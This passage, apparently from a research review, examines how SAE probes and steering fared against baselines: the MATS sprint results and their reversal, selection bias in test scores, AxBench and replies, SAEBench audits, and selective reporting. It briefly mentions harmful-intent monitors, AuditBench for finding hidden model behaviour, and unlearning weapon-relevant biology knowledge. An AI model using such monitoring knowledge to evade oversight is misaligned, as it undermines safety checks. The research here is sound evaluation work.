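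Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and warned that raw activations were a strong baseline. They studied one topic and gave no margins of error, so nobody could tell whether the advantage would hold elsewhere.

### The two-week sprint

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels set out to test SAE probes on many more topics during a two-week research sprint at MATS under Neel Nanda. Much like Google DeepMind's team, they reasoned that a probe restricted to 100 latents has fewer ways to fit the wrong pattern, which should help most when there are few examples or the labels are wrong.

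In the title of their post, the researchers asked what SAE probing was good for and answered "Absolutely something!" Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training sizes, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. The researchers also flipped some training labels to imitate careless labelling, and tested the probes on correct labels. SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and on more than 60% at higher error rates.

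The post acknowledged that SAE probes still lost or tied in most comparisons with little data, so it recommended them as an extra tool. In these comparisons, the researchers favoured the baselines in one respect by using whichever of the five baseline methods scored best on the test data. But they had also chosen their SAE, which had a million latents, because it won most often on the test data.

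Some of the pattern also looks like chance. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few training examples. Extreme label noise has a similar effect. If half the labels are wrong, they contain no information, so near that point both detectors are close to guessing and chance decides many of the comparisons. But chance alone would give SAE probes about half the wins, so it doesn't fully explain a win rate above 60%.

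### Why the best of many test scores is misleading

Suppose an SAE probe and a linear probe each have a true AUC of 0.80 on every task. Their measured scores will still differ because a test set is only a sample. The sprint used 300 test examples, which gives an AUC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.026 if half the examples are positive. The invented scores below are all within one standard error of 0.80.

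| Task | Linear probe, test | SAE probe, test | Higher of the two test scores | Better on validation data | Test score of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Linear | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | SAE | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | SAE | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | Linear | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.815 | | 0.803 |

Anyone who takes the higher test score on each task will report that SAE probes win half the time and that adding them raises the average from 0.805 to 0.815. A practitioner couldn't get that improvement, because they have to choose a method using validation data, before seeing the test scores. The validation scores here are as noisy as the test scores, so a practitioner who relies on them will choose the SAE probe on one task where it happens to do well and on another where it does badly, and the gain disappears.

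The inflation grows with the number of candidates. If σ is the standard error and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of two equally good detectors scores 0.56σ above its true score on average, and the highest-scoring of ten scores 1.54σ above. With σ at 0.026, that is about 0.015 for two and 0.040 for ten. Detectors tested on the same examples tend to have correlated errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

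Kramár and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on a subset of the 113 datasets, 100 times each with different random seeds. The best seed scored 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above the median one, depending on the kind of probe. Some seeds may produce better probes, but a researcher who compared the best of 100 runs of a new method with a single run of the old one could report a gain of about one percentage point even if the new method were no better.

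### The quiver of arrows

For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. They imagined a practitioner with a quiver of probing methods, each of them an arrow, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the quiver would lead to better results. On each dataset, they picked the baseline method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes, picked again in the same way, and subtracted:

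benefit = test AUC of the method picked with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method picked without them

If the practitioner picks a baseline both times, the benefit is zero. If they pick an SAE probe, the benefit may be positive or negative, depending on whether choosing by validation data led to the better probe.

The five baselines were logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used either 16 or 128 latents each, from SAEs of three sizes. The researchers picked the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples, as Google DeepMind's team did.

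When data were plentiful and balanced, this procedure picked SAE probes on just 14 of the 113 tasks, and doing so slightly lowered test performance. If all the candidates had been equally good, the six SAE probes should have beaten the five baselines on about half the tasks. The researchers expected SAE probes to lose under these conditions, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations and a large training set leaves little for its concepts to add.

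The researchers hoped SAE probes would do better with few examples or with very unequal numbers of positive and negative ones. The procedure picked SAE probes more often in these settings, on up to 40 datasets, but the average benefit was still not meaningfully above zero. The higher count was partly because several methods often had perfect validation scores when there were only a handful of examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

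The authors discuss two of the test's flaws. They chose the SAEs' sparsity level and the number of latents partly from test scores, which leaked a little information in the SAEs' favour. The second flaw worked against the SAEs, because having six SAE probes made it more likely that one would reach a high validation score by luck and then score lower on the test data. To check whether this explained the negative result, they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

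### How the early successes disappeared

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes three reversals. One concerned the wins on very noisy data. When the authors picked the method by validation AUC instead of the highest test AUC, they could no longer reliably tell which method was better, and concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance.

In the paper, the researchers tested noisy labels by comparing one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They didn't use the quiver test because it depends on good validation data, and if the training labels are unreliable, so are the validation labels. They found no average improvement at any level of noise. Their SAE had about 16,000 latents, whereas the one in the sprint had a million, which may partly explain why the result changed. The SAE probe still scored higher on many individual datasets, but a practitioner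 with noisy labels would have no good way of knowing which ones.

The next reversal concerned finding faults in datasets, which the researchers had presented in the sprint as one of the most interesting uses of SAE probes. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text and also on many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." When they had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

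An ordinary linear probe trained on CoLA found the same kind of error and flagged the same sentence about tobacco. The result was similar for the latent that separated human from ChatGPT writing by its punctuation. Nanda suggested running a linear probe for that task over a large collection of ordinary text to see which tokens it scored highest. The researchers did this on 2.8 million tokens, and the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

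SAEs kept a practical advantage here because looking up a latent on Neuronpedia is easier than running a probe over millions of tokens. The authors also suspect that their linear-probe method would miss a fault that was only the second or third most useful clue, whereas an SAE lists many clues separately.

One result in the paper still seems to favour SAEs. On the CoLA sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the linear probe. However, the right answer on those sentences is always the opposite of CoLA's label, so a detector that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would score 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The latent may have done well partly because it matched CoLA's labels less closely. Across all the sentences, the three detectors were about equally accurate.

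The last reversal involved probes that use every token in a prompt. Most of the study used only the last token, and in that setting SAE probes scored highest on 2.2% of datasets. Bricken and colleagues had found that max-pooling made SAEs competitive, so the researchers tried it on 60 randomly chosen datasets. The SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%.

But the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, while the baseline still used only the last token. Max-pooling the raw activations, as the Anthropic team had done, doesn't make the comparison fair. The highest value of a latent for pathogens shows whether pathogens came up anywhere in the prompt. A single raw activation usually doesn't correspond to one concept, so its highest value might come from a name in one prompt and a comma in the next.

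A better baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t. The weights v measure how strongly each token indicates the property, as in an ordinary linear probe. The weights q determine aₜ, the share of attention each token gets, and the shares add up to 1. Training adjusts both v and q. In a long message with one dangerous sentence, the probe can learn to ignore nearly everything else. Anthropic's team had suggested at the end of its note that this kind of pooling might help probes on both SAE latents and raw activations.

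Once the researchers added this attention probe to the baselines, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. They also began using validation data to choose between last-token and whole-prompt versions of both methods, so the stronger baseline may account for only part of the drop. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60 datasets, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If 46 is the right denominator, the rise and fall involved fewer than ten datasets.

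### Later tests of SAE probes

Since then, other researchers have found both successes and failures. *SynthSAEBench* repeated the comparison on its artificial activations using the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Commenters had objected to the original study that even a perfect SAE might lose. The new result helps answer that objection, because a perfect SAE would have a latent for every direction the probes had to detect in this test.

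Newer SAE designs have not improved probing much. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that could have been due to chance. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* reported a new design that outperformed older SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

Two companies have reported successes. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that max-pooled SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations at tasks such as detecting harassment and violence. However, their raw probes used the last token or max-pooling, not the attention probe that had removed most of the SAEs' advantage in the earlier study. They recommended SAE probes only where computing power is limited,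 and otherwise preferred to tell the model what to look for and then train an ordinary probe on its activations.

The other success is harder to attribute to a weak baseline. In 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described detectors for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. The researchers had to train on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy. On real messages, SAE probes found more personal information than probes on raw activations, including attention probes that the team had tuned extensively. The SAE probes also generally did better when some training labels were wrong, the advantage that Kantamneni and Engels had reported in their sprint and then withdrawn.

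Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an interest in such a result, but its researchers wrote that it surprised them. They suggested that their SAE generalised better because it had fewer latents for each activation, or that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Much of the text was also in Japanese, and SAE probes did not outperform ordinary ones on English-only data without added errors. A smaller language model that the team trained for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another.

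A success on one task is compatible with the negative study, in which SAE probes also beat the baselines on some datasets. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and took a similar view of another positive result, by Gallifant and colleagues. Gallifant's team used a different classifier and compared its SAE probes only with last-token baselines. To find out why the results differ, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a study that varies one choice at a time while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

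### Stopping at the first success

Nobody hid a result in this project. The sprint's post reported what the researchers had found, including the settings where SAE probes didn't help. If they had moved on to another topic after two weeks, no one would have run the experiments that contradicted the post, and even a complete register of finished studies would not have revealed any unpublished results.

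The effect on readers would have been the same as if the team had run those experiments and concealed them. Suppose 100 projects each test a useless method, and 30 get an encouraging early result that stronger baselines would overturn in 27 cases. If every team keeps checking and reports what it finds, the literature contains three false successes. It contains 30 if every team stops at the encouraging result, or if every team does the further checks and hides the 27 reversals.

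Researchers can easily stop too early when a result is exciting, because the project feels finished in a way it doesn't when a disappointing result feels like a problem to fix. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the authors admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Repeated disappointments discouraged them, but they came to see a rigorous negative result as a worthwhile contribution. In the earlier post, they had planned to look for realistic problems with noisy labels, where they expected SAE probes to do especially well. Finding one good example could have strengthened their original conclusion without testing it.

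When the paper came out in February 2025, the authors changed the title of the old post and added a correction at the top, warning that their results were now "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes are not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The original text remains below the correction, with its claims about scarce data and noisy labels unchanged. People who read the post in its first few months would see the correction only if they came back to it.

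## When a negative result counts against a method

A method can lose a test for reasons that have little to do with its quality. To conclude from a loss that the method is bad, a reader needs an argument like this:

1. The researchers applied the method competently.
2. The task is one on which a working method should win.
3. The baseline and the measurement were fair.
4. The method lost.
5. So the loss counts against the method.

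A loss can count against a method even when the assumptions are uncertain. It is evidence against the method to the extent that a useless method would have been more likely to lose than a working one. In the earlier invented example, a working SAE failed 31% of its tests and a useless one failed 84%, so each failure divided the odds that the SAE works by 2.7. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the researchers used the SAE so badly that even a working one would fail 84% of the time. A working SAE then fails 52% of its tests (0.6 × 31% + 0.4 × 84%), and each failure divides the odds by only 1.6. Doubts about the task or the measurement weaken the evidence in the same way.

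Anyone who likes a method can raise such doubts after every failure, so what matters is whether they hold up when someone checks them.

### Competence: AxBench and the replies to it

Several replies to AxBench, the steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, claim that it used SAEs badly. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the standard SAE method simply amplified the latent whose label had supplied the concept.

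Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and scored the answers to the other five. A language model acted as judge and rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), related to the instruction (r) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

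overall score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. In one example from Jørgensen, who later ran the same kind of test, the model had an "alcohol" latent turned up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing, and the response scored 0.

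| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | AUC for detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the AxBench team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

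Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. It takes the average activations on text with a concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and adds the result to the model's activations as it runs. It beat the SAEs at steering, but the linear probe, another simple baseline, did worse than the SAEs.

The labels seem to have caused much of the SAEs' poor detection performance. When the researchers chose latents using the training examples instead of the labels, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues concede that the SAEs' poor performance partly reflects the limits of automatic labelling. But choosing latents using the training examples did not improve steering.

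*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers the explanation that a latent can respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. One latent was active on the word "primary", but turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school". Turning up another, tied to hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

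Arad and colleagues therefore gave each latent an output score. To compute it, they amplified the latent while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words most closely tied to that latent. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents that scored at least 0.1.

| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
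|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's published ones. Compared with the scores from their own unfiltered run, filtering improved steering 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the increase over the published score appeared in the rerun before any filtering. They suggest that this may be due to their different sample of instructions or the instability of language-model judges. They did not rerun the other methods, so it is unknown whether those scores would have risen too.

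The filter also discards concepts. ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts at a layer, but the filtered SAE average covers only those whose latent passed the filter. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed. In a separate sample of latents, even a threshold ten times lower removed about 60%. If the filter rejects the only latent for a subject, it doesn't help someone who wants the model to discuss that subject.

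Later work found better filters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token predictions, which improved average steering scores on all three models tested. The gain over selecting by output score was about 53%. The same paper found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, and this link disappeared after selection.

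Jørgensen got new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. The method finds latents that are active on an unusually large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag, drops those with very low output scores, and keeps the 50 best matches. On several of the 11 sites Jørgensen tried, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting.

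Jørgensen also steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely agreed with AxBench's. This suggests that Wu and colleagues ran the steering properly and that the improvement came from the choice of latents and labels. Jørgensen mentions another possible cause, that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

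The new test was also easier, because the 50 best matches are by design the topics that the SAE captures most clearly. Prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA score, by contrast, comes from AxBench's original concepts. When Jørgensen tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, steering didn't work well.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, because they ran the simple baselines themselves. On Llama 2 7B, the best existing SAE method they tested successfully changed the sentiment of the output 66% of the time, compared with 48% for the better of two simple methods. For making text less toxic, the figures were 81% and 71%. The SAEs' advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where they did no better than the simpler method on one of the three tasks. Choosing the best of four SAE methods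 and only two baselines favours the SAEs slightly, but not enough to explain the 18-point gap on sentiment.

These SAE methods use labelled examples to choose many latents (100 or more in the paper's experiments) and combine them into one steering direction. This is quite different from the original hope of finding a single latent with a known meaning. The comparison also leaves out prompting, the strongest method in AxBench.

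Together, the replies show that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer. Its practical advice still holds, because someone who picks a latent by its published label should expect poor results, and even the best filtered SAE score was about half of prompting's. Jørgensen calls steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model and thinks it is more useful in research than in products.

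### A fixable training defect

A failure also might not count against a method if the training was poor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes one such defect. Some language models produce a few enormous activations, often at the start of a text, and these can put up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations along a single direction. An SAE then gets most of its reconstruction score by copying that direction. Many different sets of latents can do this, so each training run arrives at a different set.

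This distorts the usual measures of quality. If w is the share of variation along the dominant direction, and the SAE copies that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. The latents that seemed most important were the least reproducible. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match in a second training run.

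Delisle and Tan fix this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recur between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

However, the defect probably doesn't explain the best-known failures. AxBench, the main experiments in the 113-dataset study, and Google DeepMind's test of harmful-intent probes all used Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected of the ten that Delisle and Tan examined. In the two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred even without the fix. The defect is a more plausible explanation for failures on other models, but someone would have to repeat those tests with corrected SAEs to check, and a more faithful and reproducible SAE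 might still lose to a linear probe.

### Whether a working method should have won

Even with a perfect SAE, which has one latent for every concept in the model, a sparse probe on the latents might perform worse than a linear probe on the activations. Harmful intent, for example, could be a blend of dozens of those concepts. The linear probe can draw on all of them at once, whereas the sparse probe can use only a few. The sparse probe's protection against misleading patterns may not matter when there are plenty of good training examples.

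Sam Marks made this point in the discussion of DeepMind's report, arguing that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. That idea isn't specific to SAEs, and Marks thought the reasons to expect it to be true were fairly weak. The negative result was therefore valuable more as evidence about the limits of interpretability in that setting than as evidence about SAEs.

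This defence of SAEs reflects badly on the rest of interpretability research. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability tool when people use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. If such a probe can do a task, interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task than researchers had thought. If another interpretability tool had outperformed SAEs instead, the result would have counted only against SAEs.

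Marks's objection doesn't apply to the linear probe that DeepMind trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. That probe could use every latent and still did worse than a probe trained on the original activations, so the result counts against SAEs in particular.

Marks would have preferred a test in which people use their understanding of the latents. For example, he and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and may rely on their gender. They used an SAE to find the latents related to gender and remove their influence, without the labelled data separating gender from profession that an ordinary probe for gender would need. But simply deleting certain words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but maintained that interpretability could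 still help on harder versions.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, instead separate tasks by whether the concept is known beforehand. In the tests that SAEs lost, somebody had already specified the concept, as when a detector looks for basketball players or a user wants the model to mention a bridge. In their examples of success, researchers used SAEs to find the concepts. One project looked for the concepts in a news headline that predict how much attention readers give it, and another looked for the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or finishes a poem.

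They also suggest why SAEs do worse than other methods when the concept is known. An SAE's copy of the activations contains less information than the original, so a detector that uses the copy has less to work with. In steering, SAEs are compared with prompting, which works well because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. Neither reason applies to a researcher who has no concept in mind and wants a list of candidate concepts.

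But Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were known, and their case rests mainly on two successes, one of them from a project by members of the same team. The ICML 2026 version is slightly more cautious. They dropped the advice against using SAEs to act on known concepts from the title, and they now say in the abstract only that SAEs "may be less effective" for this purpose.

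Critics can reply that a tool still has to be shown to be useful. In the discussion of DeepMind's report, one participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can give a quick first impression of unfamiliar data but often divide it in unhelpful ways. The same person doubted whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't use the model's internals. The study of explanations "in the wild" mentioned earlier is some evidence that they don't, because none of its three interpretability tools beat a baseline that used only the transcript.

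How much a failure should matter also depends on what people expected. Marks thought even a vague and partial understanding of a model could be useful, and had never counted on more from SAEs. Others had hoped SAEs would eventually list everything a model represents, so that nothing dangerous would go unnoticed. Marks agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed.

### Whether the measurement was fair

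A test can also fail to measure what researchers care about. Chanin audited six of the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. One of them, spurious correlation removal, was developed from the method that Marks and colleagues had used on the biographies. To compute it, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the relevant latents.

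To check the scores against known answers, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and added a perfect SAE, built from the true directions. The perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off instead of ten, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). A new SAE design that scores badly on this test might therefore be an improvement.

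The other score that Chanin advises against, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off latents for one concept leaves related concepts intact. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with the SAEs' true quality. Probing scores correlated with true quality much more strongly, between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs could be expected to capture. But they stopped distinguishing between SAEs long before the SAEs were perfect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE classified single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' directions matched the true ones only moderately well.

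Random variation is a separate problem. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores have to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the threshold is

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores vary, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95% confidence when s comes from only five runs.

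| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last score, a design would have to reach nearly twice the average before a single comparison could reliably show an improvement, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from finding "no improvement" there. These thresholds account only for the variation from scoring the same SAE repeatedly, and differences between training runs add more.

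The most reliable score uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled for their negative study. This is some evidence that their data are good, but it doesn't show whether their comparison was fair. Chanin tested how well the scores rank SAEs against one another, and a score could rank SAEs well even if the baseline they were compared with was weak or badly tuned.

AxBench depends on a language model's judgement, which is hard to check. Jørgensen found several answers that deserved some credit for the concept and got none. In one, a model steered towards Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

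The rerun by Arad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the details matter. At layer 31, the unfiltered SAE score rose from 0.140 to 0.387, even though the latents were chosen no better. In AxBench, difference in means had beaten SAEs at that layer by only 0.018, so their order there deserves little weight. Prompting's lead was 0.93, far too large for a change of this size to erase.

### What makes a failure informative

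A failure is most informative when a working method would very probably have succeeded. Four conditions help ensure this, and a research team can meet most of them before it has any results.

Researchers testing a method should state a prediction beforehand, as Smith and colleagues did about unfamiliar prompts. Otherwise, anyone can decide after a failure that the task was never suitable. Peng and colleagues' distinction would be more convincing if someone used it to predict that SAEs will beat a particular strong baseline at discovering concepts, and then tested that prediction.

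The report should also describe how much effort went into tuning each method. After AxBench, several teams looked for better ways to choose latents, but their papers describe no comparable effort to improve difference in means. A follow-up could fix the list of concepts in advance, give both methods the same labelled examples, and rerun every baseline with the same judge. If the SAE has no usable latent for a concept, the follow-up should count that as a failure, since users would experience it as one.

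A negative result counts against a method only if the method could have succeeded. DeepMind's linear probe was nearly perfect, so another method could hardly have beaten it. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the baseline first and choosing a harder task if it leaves no room for improvement. They can also test an ideal version of the method on artificial data, as Chanin did with a perfect SAE. If even the ideal version loses, they can't use that task to tell whether the real one works.

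Finally, a negative result counts against a method only if its margin of error is small enough to exclude a useful gain. Suppose an improvement of 0.02 in AUC would justify using an SAE, and the SAE does worse by 0.005 in a test. If the standard error is 0.02, the 95% interval runs from −0.044 to +0.034, so the SAE may well be worth using. If the standard error is 0.005, the interval runs from −0.015 to +0.005, which rules out a gain of 0.02.

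One dataset is rarely enough to rule out a small gain. With 300 test examples and an AUC of about 0.80, the difference in AUC between two detectors has a standard error of up to about 0.037 if their errors are independent. Averaging over 113 datasets of that size would reduce it to about 0.0035. A team could then rule out an average gain of 0.02 with some confidence, although SAE probes might still be much better on a few tasks. Such a result is a good reason not to use SAE probes by default, but a weaker reason to reject them for a particular task that nobody has tested.

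## How selective reporting changes the picture of which tools work

Selective reporting could mislead readers about interpretability tools even if they judged every published test correctly. If researchers report only some of the comparisons they run, and are more likely to report those in which a new tool does better, then readers who treat the reported comparisons as typical will think new tools are better than they are.

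### Testing the argument

Researchers almost certainly run more comparisons than they report, mostly for innocent reasons. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tools for finding hidden behaviour in language models, the team compared versions of its tools on 12 practice models before the main test. Few readers would want to see all of those comparisons. Omissions are harder to interpret in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, who numbered their 113 datasets from 5 to 163 because they had collected them for other purposes and discarded some. The gaps in the numbering leave room for up to 46 discarded datasets. The team may have dropped them for mundane reasons, such as duplication, but readers can't check how SAEs would have done on them.

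There is less evidence that interpretability researchers prefer to report successes, though surveys in other sciences and a few first-hand accounts suggest that they do. The published record was too small to show this preference in early 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three successes and two failures of SAEs on downstream tasks.

Experts make some allowance for selective reporting when they read the published record. Google DeepMind's team, for example, treated the shortage of published successes with SAEs as evidence against them. But correcting for selection properly requires knowing roughly how many tests failed, and even experts don't know that.

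Selective reporting must also favour some tools over others to give a false picture of which ones work. If researchers hid the same share of unfavourable results for every tool, every tool would look too good, but the best might still look best. Selection is probably less even than that, because people write papers to introduce new methods, and few set out to show that prompting or a linear probe still works. Selective reporting is therefore likely to make new methods look better than they are compared with the baselines.

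### Hidden failures or weak baselines

Weak baselines, rather than selective reporting, may explain why early claims did not hold up. The best evidence is Kantamneni and colleagues' test of whole-prompt probes, in which the SAE probes' win rate fell by more than half after the team added a stronger baseline. The higher win rate would have been misleading even if every result had been reported.

Weak baselines and selective publication can produce the same published record. Suppose ten papers report that sparse autoencoders beat a baseline, and later tests overturn eight of those results. This could happen if ten teams each ran one test against a weak baseline and all of them published. It could also happen if sixty teams ran tests against a good baseline, ten won, mostly by luck, and the other fifty published nothing.

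Repeating the ten tests with their original baselines and new data would help distinguish weak baselines from luck. If the baselines were weak, SAEs should win nearly every time, but if the teams were lucky, most of the wins should disappear. Replication can't detect every kind of selection, though. If SAEs really were better on ten tasks out of sixty and nobody reported the other fifty, all ten wins would replicate, and readers would still overestimate how often SAEs help. Only a record of the tests that teams started could reveal the missing fifty, and nobody keeps one.

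The two problems can also reinforce each other, because if researchers give little prominence to evidence for a strong baseline, the next team is more likely to choose a weak one. In the discussion with Marks about DeepMind's report, one participant recalled tests from 2023 in which the difference in means worked very well for both detection and steering, while linear probes were good only at detection. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the participant now thinks they might have deserved their own paper.

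### Removing knowledge from a model

Comparing early claims about each use with later tests gives some idea of what went wrong. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove from two small Gemma models knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for one of the models. They then chose latents related to the subject and set them to a fixed negative value wherever they were active.

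In one example, a latent was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting its activation to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to about −20 changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats from right to wrong, with very little effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

The researchers then changed 10 to 50 latents at once and compared the results with those of an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but apparently less to the prediction of ordinary text. If the researchers had reported only the effect on text prediction, SAEs would have looked like the better tool.

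Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered by replacing them with random ones. The random directions caused much less unlearning in one model but worked just as well in the other. In the second model, it may be that the SAE only detected biology and any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

One of the first published tests of unlearning with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in 2024, was unfavourable. It concluded that SAE training or its method of changing latents would have to improve a great deal. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) has since claimed success in its title, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) takes up the same problem. The 2024 failure therefore hasn't settled the question, but it also didn't follow an earlier success that had hidden other failures.

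### Telling facts apart

A language model can store both the fact that Paris is in France and the fact that it is in Europe. If SAE latents correspond to separate concepts, researchers should be able to change one of these facts without changing the other. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using 40 cities and four public SAEs.

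The researchers ran the model on a city such as Paris and replaced some of its latents with the values they take for Tokyo. If the replaced latents were the ones for country, the model should then place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The researchers trained a procedure to choose which latents to swap, and did the same for neurons, here meaning individual entries in the model's list of activations. The score is the average of country accuracy and continent accuracy.

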